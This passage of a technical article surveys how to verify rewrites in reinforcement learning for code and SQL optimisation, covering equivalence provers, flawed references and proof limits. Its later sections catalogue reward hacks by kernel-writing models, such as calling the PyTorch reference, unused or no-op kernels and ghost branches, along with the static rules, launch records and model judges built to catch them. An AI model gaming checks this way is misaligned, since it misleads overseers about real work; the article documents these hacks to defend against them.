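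The penalty is sound even though nobody knows whether the rewrite was equivalent. The original finished within the limit and the rewrite did not, so the rewrite is slower and has no value as an optimisation. Skipping the group is also reasonable, but it discards the slowest queries, which can often be sped up the most. With a limit of 120 seconds, the policy would never learn from the 15-minute warehouse query in the introduction.

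A builder can keep such queries by running each original once before training, with a generous time limit, and storing its result and running time. Another option is to check equivalence on a small database and measure speed on a large one. When Lin and colleagues ran 131 pairs of original and optimised queries with a five-minute limit, 18.3 per cent timed out on a 10-gigabyte database, 6.1 per cent on a 3-gigabyte version and 1.5 per cent on a 0.1-gigabyte version. The smaller database has to contain the edge cases, or the check will produce more false accepts.

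Diff-SQL treats a timeout quite differently. Its rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Same results as the original | +1.0 |
| Rewrite times out | +0.1 |
| Failure of the test system | 0 |
| Query left unchanged | −0.1 |
| Different results | −0.5 |
| Unusable edit, or error when run | −1.0 |

Lin and colleagues give a query that times out a reward of 0.1, reasoning that it is at least valid SQL. They do not reward speed, because a separate stage proposes the optimisation and this one only repairs it. But their scheme can still favour slow queries. A rewrite that finishes and has a chance s of being correct earns 1.5s − 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.1 only if s is above 40 per cent. On a hard query, where s may be lower, the policy would earn more on average by writing something too slow to check.

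A reward for speed should not copy this value. A rewrite that times out when the original does not should score no higher than any other failure. A fault in the test system should be handled differently, because it provides no information about the rewrite. Diff-SQL gives it a zero, but the update would still reinforce that rollout if every other rewrite in its group returned wrong results. It would be safer to rerun the test or exclude that rollout from the group.

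### When the reference is wrong

The comparison also assumes that the reference is right. If it isn't, training discourages correct answers and reinforces those that repeat the error. Thinking Machines had experts audit about 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with reference queries. The reference query was wrong in 52.1 per cent of the examples, and 61.1 per cent had at least one error when flawed questions and background information were also counted.

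The company then trained Qwen3-235B twice, once on the original data and once on a corrected version. The corrected data raised accuracy by 16 per cent on a cleaned version of BIRD's own test set, and by 12 and 14 per cent on two harder benchmarks that were not involved in the cleaning. The gains on these outside benchmarks are good evidence that the model learned more than the habits of the people who made the corrections.

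Automatic review could not have replaced the experts. When OpenAI's o3 flagged an error, it was right 90.6 per cent of the time, but it found only 24.5 per cent of the errors that people found.

BIRD's errors arose because people had to translate a question into a query. In program optimisation, the reference defines the task, so a rewrite that reproduces a bug in the original counts as correct. The more common problem there is a reference that can return different outputs for the same input. Some early KernelBench tasks had this problem because they carried hidden state from one call to the next. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed this by making the state an explicit input and output.

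Queries have the same weakness. One example in *Diff-SQL* calculates an age from the current date, so a stored result becomes wrong when the year changes. Another numbers its rows without specifying an order, so the database may number them differently when it chooses a new execution plan. A verifier would reject correct rewrites of both queries.

Running each reference several times before training will expose many of these cases, especially if the builder changes the date, the execution plan or the number of threads between runs. If a reference does not match its own earlier output under the verifier's rule, the builder should repair the task or remove it. Repeated runs cannot reveal a reference that is consistently wrong, so the builder also needs a separate check, such as the independent human solutions that Chambon and colleagues used or a review by an expert.

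## Proving that two programs or queries are equivalent

A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those that tests would miss. Within its scope, a sound proof therefore leaves no errors that a model could exploit to earn a speed reward. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5 per cent of the GPU kernels an optimisation system had accepted.

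No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, because it could then also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. For any program P, one can write two small functions. The first always returns 0. The second takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 otherwise. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, so deciding whether they are equivalent would also decide whether P stops. Equivalence of SQL queries is also undecidable in general.

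A practical prover can therefore return up to three answers: *yes* when it finds a proof, *no* when it finds a counterexample (an input on which the two programs give different outputs), and *unknown* when it runs out of time or meets a construct it cannot handle. A prover is *sound* if every yes is right, and its *coverage* is the share of pairs for which it returns yes.

### Solvers for SQL

Most SQL provers translate both queries into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. Suppose a rewrite shortens the filter `price > 5 AND price > 3` to `price > 5`. The solver looks for a price that passes one filter and fails the other. None exists, so the filters are equivalent. If a rewrite drops the seemingly pointless filter `price = price`, the solver finds a counterexample. SQL does not treat a missing value as equal to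 itself, so the original query removes rows with no price and the rewrite keeps them. The rewrite would have passed a test on a database with no missing prices.

QED, one of the most capable of these provers, handles filters and ordinary joins well. Like the other provers, it handles totals, grouping, outer joins and nested queries poorly, and these are common in the slow analytical queries most worth rewriting. In *Query Rewriting via LLMs*, Dharwada, Devrani and colleagues (2025) used QED to check rewrites of TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of retail queries. QED proved only 9 of the 26 rewrites expected to give a speedup of at least 1.5 times, although the researchers confirmed by hand that all 26 were correct.

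Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, report that existing solvers proved none of the model-written rewrites on TPC-DS equivalent, citing a later version of Dharwada and colleagues' work. The two accounts conflict, and the reason is unclear. Narasayya and Chaudhuri also ran QED themselves on rewrites of queries from real companies, and it proved none of those either.

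### Borrowing the database's own rules

Narasayya and Chaudhuri at Microsoft took a different approach with a checker called QO-Verify. A database's optimiser decides how to run a query, using transformation rules that each turn the query into another form with the same results. Normally it applies these rules to find a form that runs efficiently. QO-Verify applies them to both queries and searches for a form they share.

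For example, a query might join three tables, matching A to B on one column and B to C on another. The original query joins A to B first, written Join(Join(A, B), C), and the rewrite is Join(A, Join(C, B)). Two rules are enough to prove the two equivalent. One swaps the two sides of a join, and the other regroups a chain of joins.

1. Regrouping the original gives Join(A, Join(B, C)).
2. Swapping the inner pair of the rewrite also gives Join(A, Join(B, C)).
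3. Neither rule changes the results, so the original and the rewrite are equivalent.

This query has eight possible forms, and a query with a dozen tables has far too many to list. The optimiser avoids listing them by keeping a *memo*, a table in which equivalent pieces share one group. Both ways of joining A to B are in the same group, and every larger expression that needs that join points to the group. The memo for this query holds all eight forms in eleven entries. QO-Verify starts with the two groups that represent the whole queries. It compares the top operation of each entry and looks at the parts beneath only if the operations match. It stores the outcome for each pair to avoid repeating the comparison.

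The optimiser normally discards slow forms of a query early. QO-Verify turns this off because two fast forms may be connected only through a slow one. If it finds no common form, it returns "unknown" rather than "no", because the queries may be equivalent by a rule that nobody has written. A "yes" can be wrong if the rules or the code that implements them contain an error.

To test the method, Narasayya and Chaudhuri asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to speed up 118 queries from four companies' databases and more than 200 benchmark queries. About 32 per cent of the rewrites returned different results from the original. More than 3,100 returned the same results, and QO-Verify proved 37 per cent of those equivalent, or about a quarter of all the rewrites that ran. The median check took around 1.2 seconds, but for one query in ten, building the memo alone took at least 17.5 seconds. Restoring the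 optimiser's usual limits cut the median to 0.85 seconds and reduced coverage by about 2 percentage points.

The average hides large differences between kinds of rewrite.

| What the model was told to do | Share proved equivalent |
|---|---|
| Add hints on how to run the query | 95% |
| Compute repeated expressions once, in a named subquery | 24% |
| Merge shared or similar subqueries | 20% |
| Rewrite freely | 8% |

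Hints, such as which join method the database should use, leave the query's logic unchanged, so there is little to prove. Free rewrites change the most and are the hardest to prove equivalent to the original. One benchmark query compares each customer's sales in two years by joining a table of yearly totals to itself. A rewrite that goes through the totals once and picks out both years runs 3.6 times faster. The two are equivalent, but SQL Server had no rule connecting them, so QO-Verify returned "unknown". Narasayya and Chaudhuri worked out the missing rule by hand. Adding such rules to the optimiser would let the checker prove more rewrites equivalent and let the database make the improvement without a language model.

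*Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that Microsoft researchers have since built on QO-Verify. The tool takes a slow query, a minimum improvement and a time budget. It gets rewrites from a language model, checks each with QO-Verify, discards any that it cannot prove equivalent to the original, and runs only proved ones. In one example, the original query took 20 seconds. Within 78 seconds, the tool obtained five rewrites, ran two and found one that cut the query's running time by over 98 per cent. Proving equivalence first also saves machine time, because the tool never runs rewrites it would have to discard.

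### A cascade of weaker checks

Neither Microsoft paper trains a model. E3-Rewrite, the SQL system that learned correctness first and speed later, does put a prover inside its reward. Because the prover is often undecided, Xu and colleagues back it up with two other checks:

1. QED compares the queries. A yes gives full credit for equivalence and a no gives none.
2. If QED returns unknown, a language model judges whether the queries are equivalent.
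3. If the judge cannot decide either, the software runs both queries on sampled databases and gives credit only if the results match exactly.

The first kind of approval is a proof, the second is a judge's opinion, and the third is a test that can miss differences the sampled data doesn't expose. The policy can learn what convinces the judge, just as it can learn what a set of tests leaves out. Yet all three kinds of approval earn the same credit. If QED covers as small a share of the training queries as it did of Microsoft's, most of that credit comes from the two weaker checks.

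Adding a language-model judge to a prover may lead to many false acceptances. Ye and colleagues mention T-LLM, a compiler project that combines a formal checker with a language-model judge and reports a false-acceptance rate of 33.8 per cent. The figure comes from different code and a different judge, so it doesn't measure E3-Rewrite's error rate, but it suggests that builders should measure a judge's error rate before using it to assign reward.

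The order of the steps adds to the problem, because the software never runs a rewrite once the judge approves it. A wrong query that any small database would expose can therefore still earn full credit. Running both queries first would be safer, because a mismatch shows that they are not equivalent. The prover could then check the rewrites whose results matched, and the judge could be allowed to reject rewrites but not to approve them.

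In their evaluation of E3-Rewrite, Xu and colleagues count a rewrite as equivalent if it returns the same rows as the original query on one database. Their headline equivalence rates, including 99.6 per cent on TPC-H, therefore measure how often results matched on the database tested, and are not proofs of equivalence either.

Dharwada and colleagues' system also falls back on tests. It tries QED first and, if that fails, runs both queries on several small samples of the database. It adds artificial rows that distinguish inner joins from outer joins, and adjusts the constants in filters so that the queries return results to compare. It labels each approved rewrite "provable" or "statistical" to record which check it passed. A training system could store the same label with each reward to show how much of the policy's success depends on tests alone.

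### What to do with "unknown"

Rejecting every rewrite whose equivalence is unknown keeps the guarantee of correctness but discards some correct rewrites. The next table shows how much speed Microsoft's queries would lose as a result. For each query, Narasayya and Chaudhuri selected the fastest rewrite with matching results and the fastest one that QO-Verify could prove equivalent.

| Cut in running time | Best rewrite with matching results | Best proved rewrite |
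|---|---|---|
| Median, all queries | 38% | 3% |
| Median, company queries | 29% | 2% |
| 75th percentile, company queries | 59% | 10% |
| 90th percentile, company queries | 81% | 63% |

Some of the unproved rewrites may be wrong, so the real loss is probably smaller. Even so, the typical query gains almost nothing when a proof is required.

In training, incomplete proof coverage loses rewrites and also changes which kind the policy learns to write. Suppose the reward equals the speed score when a rewrite is proved equivalent and is zero otherwise. At the coverage rates above, a free rewrite would receive its speed score 8 per cent of the time and a hint 95 per cent of the time, so the free rewrite would need a speed score about twelve times as high to match the hint's average reward. A penalty of −1 for unproved rewrites, as in the two-gate reward, makes this worse. With a top speed score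 of 1, a free rewrite would average −0.84 at best, while a hint that saved no time would average −0.05, so the policy would learn to write hints.

This pressure may also help by leading the policy to express ambitious rewrites in a form that the prover can verify. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Ye and colleagues propose, as future work, comparing matched runs with and without a proof requirement.

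Accepting rewrites that the checker marks "unknown" removes the bias but lets wrong rewrites through again. QO-Verify never returns "no", so every rewrite would pass. If a solver can return "no", wrong rewrites would still earn reward when they were too complicated for it to analyse, and training would favour complicated rewrites.

A compromise is to test the rewrites whose equivalence is unknown and give those that pass a smaller reward. For example, a fast rewrite that passes the tests could earn 0.5, and a fast one with a proof could earn 1. This works when a group contains both kinds. If the group has no proved rewrite, the tested ones score highest, and dividing by the standard deviation can restore most of the incentive that the lower reward removed. Leaving unknown rollouts out of the update avoids this, since training then neither reinforces nor discourages them. This suggestion also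 comes from the arithmetic and needs a trial.

In deployment, the sensible default is to reject a rewritten database query if the prover can't show it is equivalent to the original, because the system can always run the original instead. In training, this default makes sense only if the prover can often confirm correct rewrites. A builder can check this beforehand by running the prover on known correct rewrites of each type, and drop the tasks on which it rarely succeeds.

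The policy can also supply the proof. Ye and colleagues asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up 189 small functions in Lean, a language that can both run code and express proofs about it. For each function, the agent had to write a faster version and a proof that it equals the original, which a small trusted program then checked. The agent succeeded on 156. One function, which finds the longest increasing sequence in a list, originally tried every combination. The agent replaced this with a table of partial results and proved the two versions equal, for a speedup of more than 4,000 times. So a proof requirement doesn't restrict a capable model to trivial changes, although the median speedup across all the functions was only 1.12 times.

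Such a checker must protect the statement being proved as well as the proof. Ye and colleagues run the checker in a fresh copy of the code, where the agent cannot alter the original function, add assumptions or swap in different compiled code.

### Three ways to check code

STOKE searches for faster sequences of machine instructions, using both tests and proof. According to Ye and colleagues, it approximates equivalence with tests during the search and validates the result afterwards. This saves time because tests quickly eliminate most bad candidates. A training loop can also screen rollouts with tests, but it has to wait for validation before giving any reward. If it rewarded rollouts for passing the tests and validated only the final model's output, the policy would already have learned to satisfy the tests.

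Compilers have a longer tradition of proof. *Translation validation* checks each piece of code a compiler produces against the code it started from, instead of proving that the compiler is always right. Alive2 does this for LLVM, a widely used compiler system, on the intermediate code between the source language and machine instructions. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), Alive2 checks that, on every input for which the original code is defined, the new code produces the same result and introduces no undefined behaviour.

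The condition applies in only one direction. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined, so a compiler may replace `x * 2 / 2` with `x`, which gives the same result whenever the original is defined. The reverse replacement is not allowed, because it would introduce an overflow for large `x`. Alive2 checks the condition with an SMT solver, and a failed check can provide a counterexample.

The third approach uses random tests to get something close to a proof of equivalence. It suits *tensor programs*, which apply arithmetic to large arrays of numbers. Mirage, a system that searches for faster tensor programs, relies on this approach. The tests calculate with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. This number system, called a *finite field*, involves no rounding.

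Suppose the original computes (a + b)c and a rewrite computes ac + bc. With a = 3, b = 5 and c = 4, both give 32, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by the prime 7. A faulty rewrite that computes ac + b gives 17, which leaves 3. The test misses this fault only if b(c − 1) is divisible by the prime, which requires b = 0 or c = 1. That happens for 13 of the 49 possible pairs of b and c when the prime is 7, and about once in a billion tests when the prime is near two billion.

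More generally, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/p of the inputs in a field of size p. The previous section showed that a policy can learn errors too rare for an ordinary test generator to hit. Such errors cannot occur here, because a wrong polynomial is wrong on almost all inputs. The policy also cannot fit its program to the test numbers, as long as the software draws them after the program is written.

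The guarantee applies only to programs built from certain operations. These include addition and multiplication, and Mirage extends the method to division and limited use of exponentials. The method cannot handle taking the larger of two values, because numbers in a finite field have no order. It also does not cover programs that branch on their input.

### Training a model against a compiler verifier

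The clearest example of a prover used as a training reward is *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen 2.5 3B with GRPO to optimise LLVM code. Alive2 checked whether the optimised code was correct. The task was to match or beat `instcombine`, a part of LLVM that replaces short runs of instructions with more efficient ones.

Plain GRPO struggled because so few attempts passed. Fang and colleagues therefore collected the failures from a first run, together with Alive2's error messages, and fine-tuned the model to predict the message and then repair the code. Next came reinforcement learning for correctness, with the reward

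r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the output of `instcombine`. The last term, b, measures textual similarity to that output, from 0 to 1. A proved answer in the right format earns at least 2, and an unproved one earns at most 2. The similarity term gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, but it also rewards wrong code that resembles `instcombine`'s output.

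Only then did they reward speed. With u as the speedup over unoptimised code, the new reward was

r = min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ if Alive2 proves the code equivalent and u > 1, and r = 0 otherwise

U is the speedup at which the reward reaches its maximum, and γ is a number above 1 that weights the reward towards large gains. With U = 3 and γ = 2, a speedup of 1.5 would earn 0.06, a speedup of 2 would earn 0.25 and a speedup of 3 would earn 1. A copy of the input earns nothing, as under a collapsed reward, and an unknown result also earns nothing.

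The table shows Alive2's verdicts on 4,386 test functions.

| Outcome | Before training | After correctness stage | After speed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Of these, copies of the input (share of all outputs) | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Proved wrong | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Unknown | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The correctness rates in the first column can be misleading, because most of the untrained model's correct answers were copies. The speed stage did not reduce correctness. The final model's code was on average 2.30 times faster than unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. It was faster than `instcombine` on 20.1 per cent of the functions and slower on 22.6 per cent. Where a proof failed, Fang and colleagues kept the original code, so the average includes those functions at no speedup.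 These speeds come from adding up estimates for each instruction, not from timing the code.

The share of unknowns is tiny in large part because of the choice of task. Fang and colleagues trained only on functions for which Alive2 could prove that `instcombine`'s own output was correct, and they built the test set in much the same way. They also limited function length, and `instcombine` makes local changes that rarely involve complicated loops. Vectorisation, which reorganises a loop to process several values at once, is harder to verify. Ye and colleagues note that Alive2 accepted only 38.2 per cent of the test programs in LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system for that task.

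*Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SuperCoder, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. The model's reward combined test results with speed relative to `gcc -O3`, a standard compiler at a high optimisation setting. Its programs passed their tests 96.0 per cent of the time and ran 1.47 times faster than the compiler's. Optimised code is much harder to beat than unoptimised code, so this smaller speedup is arguably the more impressive one. But passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof of equivalence, so the 96.0 per cent does not show that SuperCoder is correct more often than LLM-VeriOpt, at 89.9 per cent. Fang and colleagues add that SuperCoder's accuracy falls to zero unless its prompt includes the compiler's optimised output.

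### Proofs for GPU kernels

A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once, so it can contain *data races*, which tests are poor at finding. In a data race, one thread writes to a memory location while another is using it, and nothing fixes the order. A kernel with a race may give the right answer every time on one GPU and fail on another. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a checker that looks for races and compares results in one pass.

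Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, so for inputs x₁ to x₄ the output is a formula in those symbols. It runs the threads one at a time up to the next barrier, where they must wait for one another, and records which memory each thread has touched. Two conflicting accesses between barriers are a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that, if there is no race or deadlock, any other order of execution gives the same formula. Finally, Volta checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

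Volta avoids undecidability by restricting the kernels it accepts. The number of threads, the array sizes, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch must be known in advance. Many fast kernels meet these conditions, and KernelBench's fixed input sizes would help meet them. Checking the formulas took less than three minutes on all the benchmarks that Driscoll and colleagues tried, including matrix multiplication and attention.

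*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) uses language-model agents to write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. People review a formal model of the GPU once for each programming language, and Lean checks every proof built on it, so an agent's mistake leads to a failed proof rather than a false one. Working with a simple coding agent, GLM 5.3 produced fully verified kernels for 10 of 12 basic tasks, and Opus 5.5 did so for all 5 harder ones. The system also verified 9 of 10 kernels taken from software that companies use to run language models, and the tenth contained a previously unreported data race. If LARK finds no proof, the result counts as unknown because the kernel may still be correct.

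Both systems check finished kernels, and neither paper uses the results to train a policy. Tehrani and colleagues did train one, relying on tests, static code analysis and a language model that looked for hacks. Volta's speed and LARK's coverage suggest that a proof-based reward for kernels is now feasible, at least for tasks with fixed sizes.

### What a proof leaves out

Volta, LARK and the finite-field method all use exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so programs proved equivalent can still give different outputs. For example, the textbook formula for softmax divides the exponential of each input by the sum of all the exponentials. Careful implementations first subtract the largest input from every input, which keeps the exponentials small and changes nothing in exact arithmetic. Volta correctly proves the two versions equivalent. But the exponential of 89 is too large to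 represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so the textbook version fails on inputs that the careful one handles.

A speed reward could therefore teach a policy to drop the subtraction, and the proof would still succeed. Tests with standard normal inputs would also miss the error, since such values almost never exceed 6. Tests with large inputs would catch it if run in the number format the program actually uses. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports errors in generated kernels that both conventional tests and proofs over real numbers or integers miss, and includes floating-point behaviour in its proofs.

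Alive2 is also limited in how it handles loops. It checks a loop by *unrolling* it, writing out a fixed number of rounds, and ignores runs that need more. In the earlier example, a formula replaces a loop that adds up the integers below n, but the formula overflows once n passes about 46,300. A checker that unrolls the loop ten times only examines small n, where the formula is correct, so it accepts the faulty rewrite. Fang and colleagues found a couple of functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably for this kind of reason. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) tries to get around Alive2's limits by having a language model complete Lean proofs, and evaluates the approach on 148 LLVM transformations.

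Every proof also depends on a description of the system the program runs on. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so its proofs don't rule out a kernel writing outside its allotted memory. In SQL, the description includes the database's rules. Dharwada and colleagues give a rewrite that is valid only if certain columns never contain missing values. If the database doesn't enforce that rule, a prover that assumes it holds will accept a query that later returns wrong rows.

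Rounding depends on the order of the steps, so requiring a proof of bit-for-bit equality would rule out most useful kernel optimisations. Ye and colleagues suggest proving instead that the outputs stay within a stated error of each other. The builder then has to choose that error as carefully as a test tolerance.

A reward based on proof still needs tests. The proof covers the logic for all inputs, and a smaller set of runs on the real hardware covers rounding, extreme values, long loops and memory limits.

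## Code that passes the check without doing the work

Neither tests nor proofs of equivalence can reject a candidate that copies the reference, or one that calls the reference and returns its answer, because the results always match. Equivalence is especially easy to prove for such code, because it runs the same computation as the reference.

A copied C++ program or SQL query is harmless but useless. GPU kernel tasks allow subtler ways to avoid the work, because a candidate is ordinary Python code that can mix new kernels with calls to PyTorch. It can leave most of the work to PyTorch and still look like a new kernel. Rewarding such code teaches the policy to avoid the skill it is supposed to learn.

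### Six ways to hand the work back

Tehrani and colleagues at Makora identified six types of hack while training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. In a typical hack, PyTorch still computes the answer.

- **Baseline kernel.** The code calls the PyTorch operation that it should replace.
- **Forgotten kernel.** The code defines a kernel but never calls it.
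- **Ghost optimization.** The kernel sits in a branch that never runs, so the program always falls back on PyTorch.
- **Identity kernel.** The kernel runs, but it only copies a result that PyTorch has already computed.
- **No-op kernel.** The kernel does arithmetic that changes nothing, such as adding zero.
- **Unused output.** The kernel does a real computation, and the program ignores the result.

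None of these hacks makes the program faster, and the last three usually make it slightly slower. They still earn reward because most reward functions, including Makora's, give some credit for correctness alone unless a separate check rejects the code. The next section covers other hacks, which tamper with the clock or the test software and can produce enormous false speedups.

### A stronger model and a list of banned words

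Baronio and colleagues saw the simplest of these hacks early in their work on Kevin, a model that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level GPU language. Their first experiments used small models. One, with 7 billion parameters, copied the reference code, inherited it under a new name, or wrote a faulty kernel with a fallback to PyTorch. Rollouts with these hacks were probably often the only ones to get a positive reward, and the model never learned the task.

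The researchers switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels from the start. They also gave zero reward to any candidate that contained a ready-made PyTorch layer or function, a Python error-handling statement, or the `pass` statement that the inherited copies relied on.

The stronger model alone would not have removed the incentive to copy the reference. Kevin's reward for a correct kernel was 0.3 plus the speedup, so a copy running at the reference's speed would earn 1.3. On the test tasks, QwQ-32B's correct attempts averaged roughly 0.7 times PyTorch's speed, even counting only the fastest kernel from eight rounds of revision. A genuine kernel at that speed would earn about 1.0, less than a copy.

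QwQ-32B also avoided the hardest part of some tasks in a less obvious way. KernelBench tasks are single operations (Level 1), short sequences of operations (Level 2) or whole neural networks (Level 3). Level 2 tasks can be sped up by *fusion*, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results need not travel to memory and back. The model fused only the light operations and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

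With sixteen attempts per task and eight rounds of revision in each, Kevin solved 82 per cent of 100 unseen tasks, compared with 56 per cent for QwQ-32B. Its average speedup was 1.10, compared with 0.53 for QwQ-32B, counting unsolved tasks as zero. In one example, Kevin wrote its own three-dimensional convolution and fused it with three operations that needed little compute. Its first version was 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch, a later one fell to 0.61, and the seventh reached 1.93. The ban had ruled out the easier option of leaving the convolution unchanged. However, the results don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the stronger model and the rest of the training.

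### What static rules miss

A static rule examines the code without running it, so it takes little compute, but it can reject legitimate code and miss code that cheats. A plain text search for `pass` would also reject a harmless comment about a network's forward pass. Legitimate kernels need parts of PyTorch to store their weights, so a ban on PyTorch has to make exceptions, and Kevin's prompt lists some. A ban also misses any form that isn't on its list. For example, a search for function names would miss a PyTorch matrix multiplication written with Python's `@` operator.

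AutoTriton's developers gave zero reward to code that lacked the marker declaring a Triton kernel. This rule is weak because it checks that a kernel exists, but not that the program uses it. Liu and colleagues classed about 10 per cent of the released model's Level 1 kernels as hacks, including some that the code never called.

Tehrani and colleagues use a more thorough rule, called *static reachability analysis*:

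1. The software parses the candidate and lists every kernel it defines.
2. It starts from the class that the test software will call and collects every name used there.
3. It follows each name to its definition and collects the names in that code too, until it finds no new ones.
4. It gives zero reward if no kernel is among the names it has collected.

This check catches a forgotten kernel if the code doesn't use another kernel. It misses a ghost optimization, because the kernel's name still appears in the code, in a branch that never runs. It also misses kernels that run but contribute nothing.

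### Recording which kernels run

Liu and colleagues modify the part of Triton that launches kernels so that it records each launch during execution. Their test software runs every candidate in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training networks and one for using them, and rejects a candidate that launches no Triton kernel in either. They added the two modes after seeing a candidate that defined a normalisation kernel but never called it. In the default training mode, that candidate also skipped the real computation, which inflated its measured speed. Anyone who copies this check should require a launch in the timed mode, because a launch in the other mode doesn't show that the timed run launched a kernel.

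They also trained a model with and without the check, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tuned on kernels that GPT-5 had written and revised over five turns. Reinforcement learning used sixteen rollouts per task and up to three turns. During training, they measured the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, applying the check when they evaluated both versions. That share stopped improving after about 50 steps in the version trained without the check, but kept rising in the other. This is good evidence that hacks hinder learning as well as distort scores, because the reward for hacks displaces the reward for real kernels.

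In the 14-billion-parameter version, the share of hacks on Level 2 fell from about 20 per cent at the start of training to about 3 per cent. On Level 1 it was 1.7 per cent. If these figures come from the same launch check, they probably understate the problem, because they leave out any hacks the check missed.

The next table shows how three automatic checks would treat each form, based on how the checks work. The last column is for the profiling ratio, the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels.

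| Form | Reachability analysis | Launch record | Profiling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel, no other kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Forgotten kernel, no other kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimization | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Identity or no-op kernel | Missed | Missed | Caught if the real work is expensive |
| Unused output | Missed | Missed | Missed if the unused work is expensive |
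| Kernel for a trivial part only | Missed | Missed | Caught |

To test whether a program uses its kernel's result, the software could overwrite that result with random numbers and run the comparison again. If the final output is still correct, the program never used the result. A similar test would replace a suspected identity kernel with a plain copy of its input. Both tests are proposals based on how the hack works and would need to be tried.

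### A language model as judge

After the reachability analysis has removed the obvious cases, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 to read the remaining code and judge whether each kernel does the work. The prompt lists the known types of hack and includes a label for unknown ones. However, the policy in training is also GPT-5, so the judge and the policy may make the same mistakes.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a similar combination. A rule-based checker looks for actual calls to Triton kernels and for PyTorch operations that do the main work. Then a larger model, Qwen3-235B, judges the code against five requirements:

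- All of the core computation has to be in Triton.
- The kernel must do more than copy its input or add zero.
- It must not omit a necessary step.
- It should address a known performance bottleneck.
- It should use the GPU's parallelism efficiently.

The last two concern the code's quality more than whether it cheats, so a strict judge could reject a genuine but clumsy kernel. Code that fails the combined check gets no reward for correctness or speed.

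Liu and colleagues call this kind of judging imprecise and prefer checks based on execution. The measured error rates give their view some support. Woo and colleagues compared their combined check with Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts on 4,000 kernels and found an error rate of 2 per cent in each direction. Opus had the same instructions, so this result shows that the judge applied them consistently, but not that the instructions were right. Human experts also labelled 22 kernels that had passed the tests. Compared with their labels, the check made one error in one direction (5 per cent) and two in the other (9 per cent). Three errors in 22 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. This small sample is more relevant than the large one, because a judge's verdict matters only for kernels that pass the tests.

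A policy can learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes, but Woo and colleagues found no sign of this on Level 1. When they rescored the models with Opus instead of the training judge, the trained models kept their lead over AutoTriton, and every correctness score stayed within 3 points.

The launch record is more precise but narrower, since it can show that a kernel ran but not whether the kernel contributed anything. Of these defences, only a judge can recognise an unfamiliar trick. It makes sense to start with the rules, which take little compute, then run the tests with launch recording, and send the judge only the candidates that would otherwise earn reward.

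### How much depends on the definition

Woo and colleagues scored several models with and without their functional check. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten attempts was correct. The two TritonRL versions in the table used supervised training examples written by different models, and the second also trained on varied input sizes.

| Model | Level 1, without check | Level 1, with check | Level 2, without check | Level 2, with check |
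|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| TritonRL, DeepSeek-R1 examples | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| TritonRL, GPT-OSS examples | 88 | 88 | 37 | 28 |

Two teams' results imply different amounts of cheating by AutoTriton on Level 2. Its fall from 94 to 1 per cent suggests near-total cheating, whereas Liu and colleagues, who also count hacks as failures, found that 30.6 per cent of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. The teams used different GPUs and prompts, but the main reason for the gap is probably that they define a hack differently. For example, a program that fuses two operations that need little compute in Triton and leaves a convolution to PyTorch passes the launch-record check but fails the functional check.

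The stricter reading is hard to defend as a measure of cheating, because the evaluation prompt that Woo and colleagues used explicitly allows the model to choose freely which operators to replace and to leave others unchanged. Claude 3.7 and the untrained Qwen model also lost most of their Level 2 score, although neither had trained against these tests. Much of the drop therefore reflects a requirement that the prompt did not state. A builder who wants every operation in a custom kernel should say so in the prompt, since otherwise the policy has to learn the rule by losing reward.

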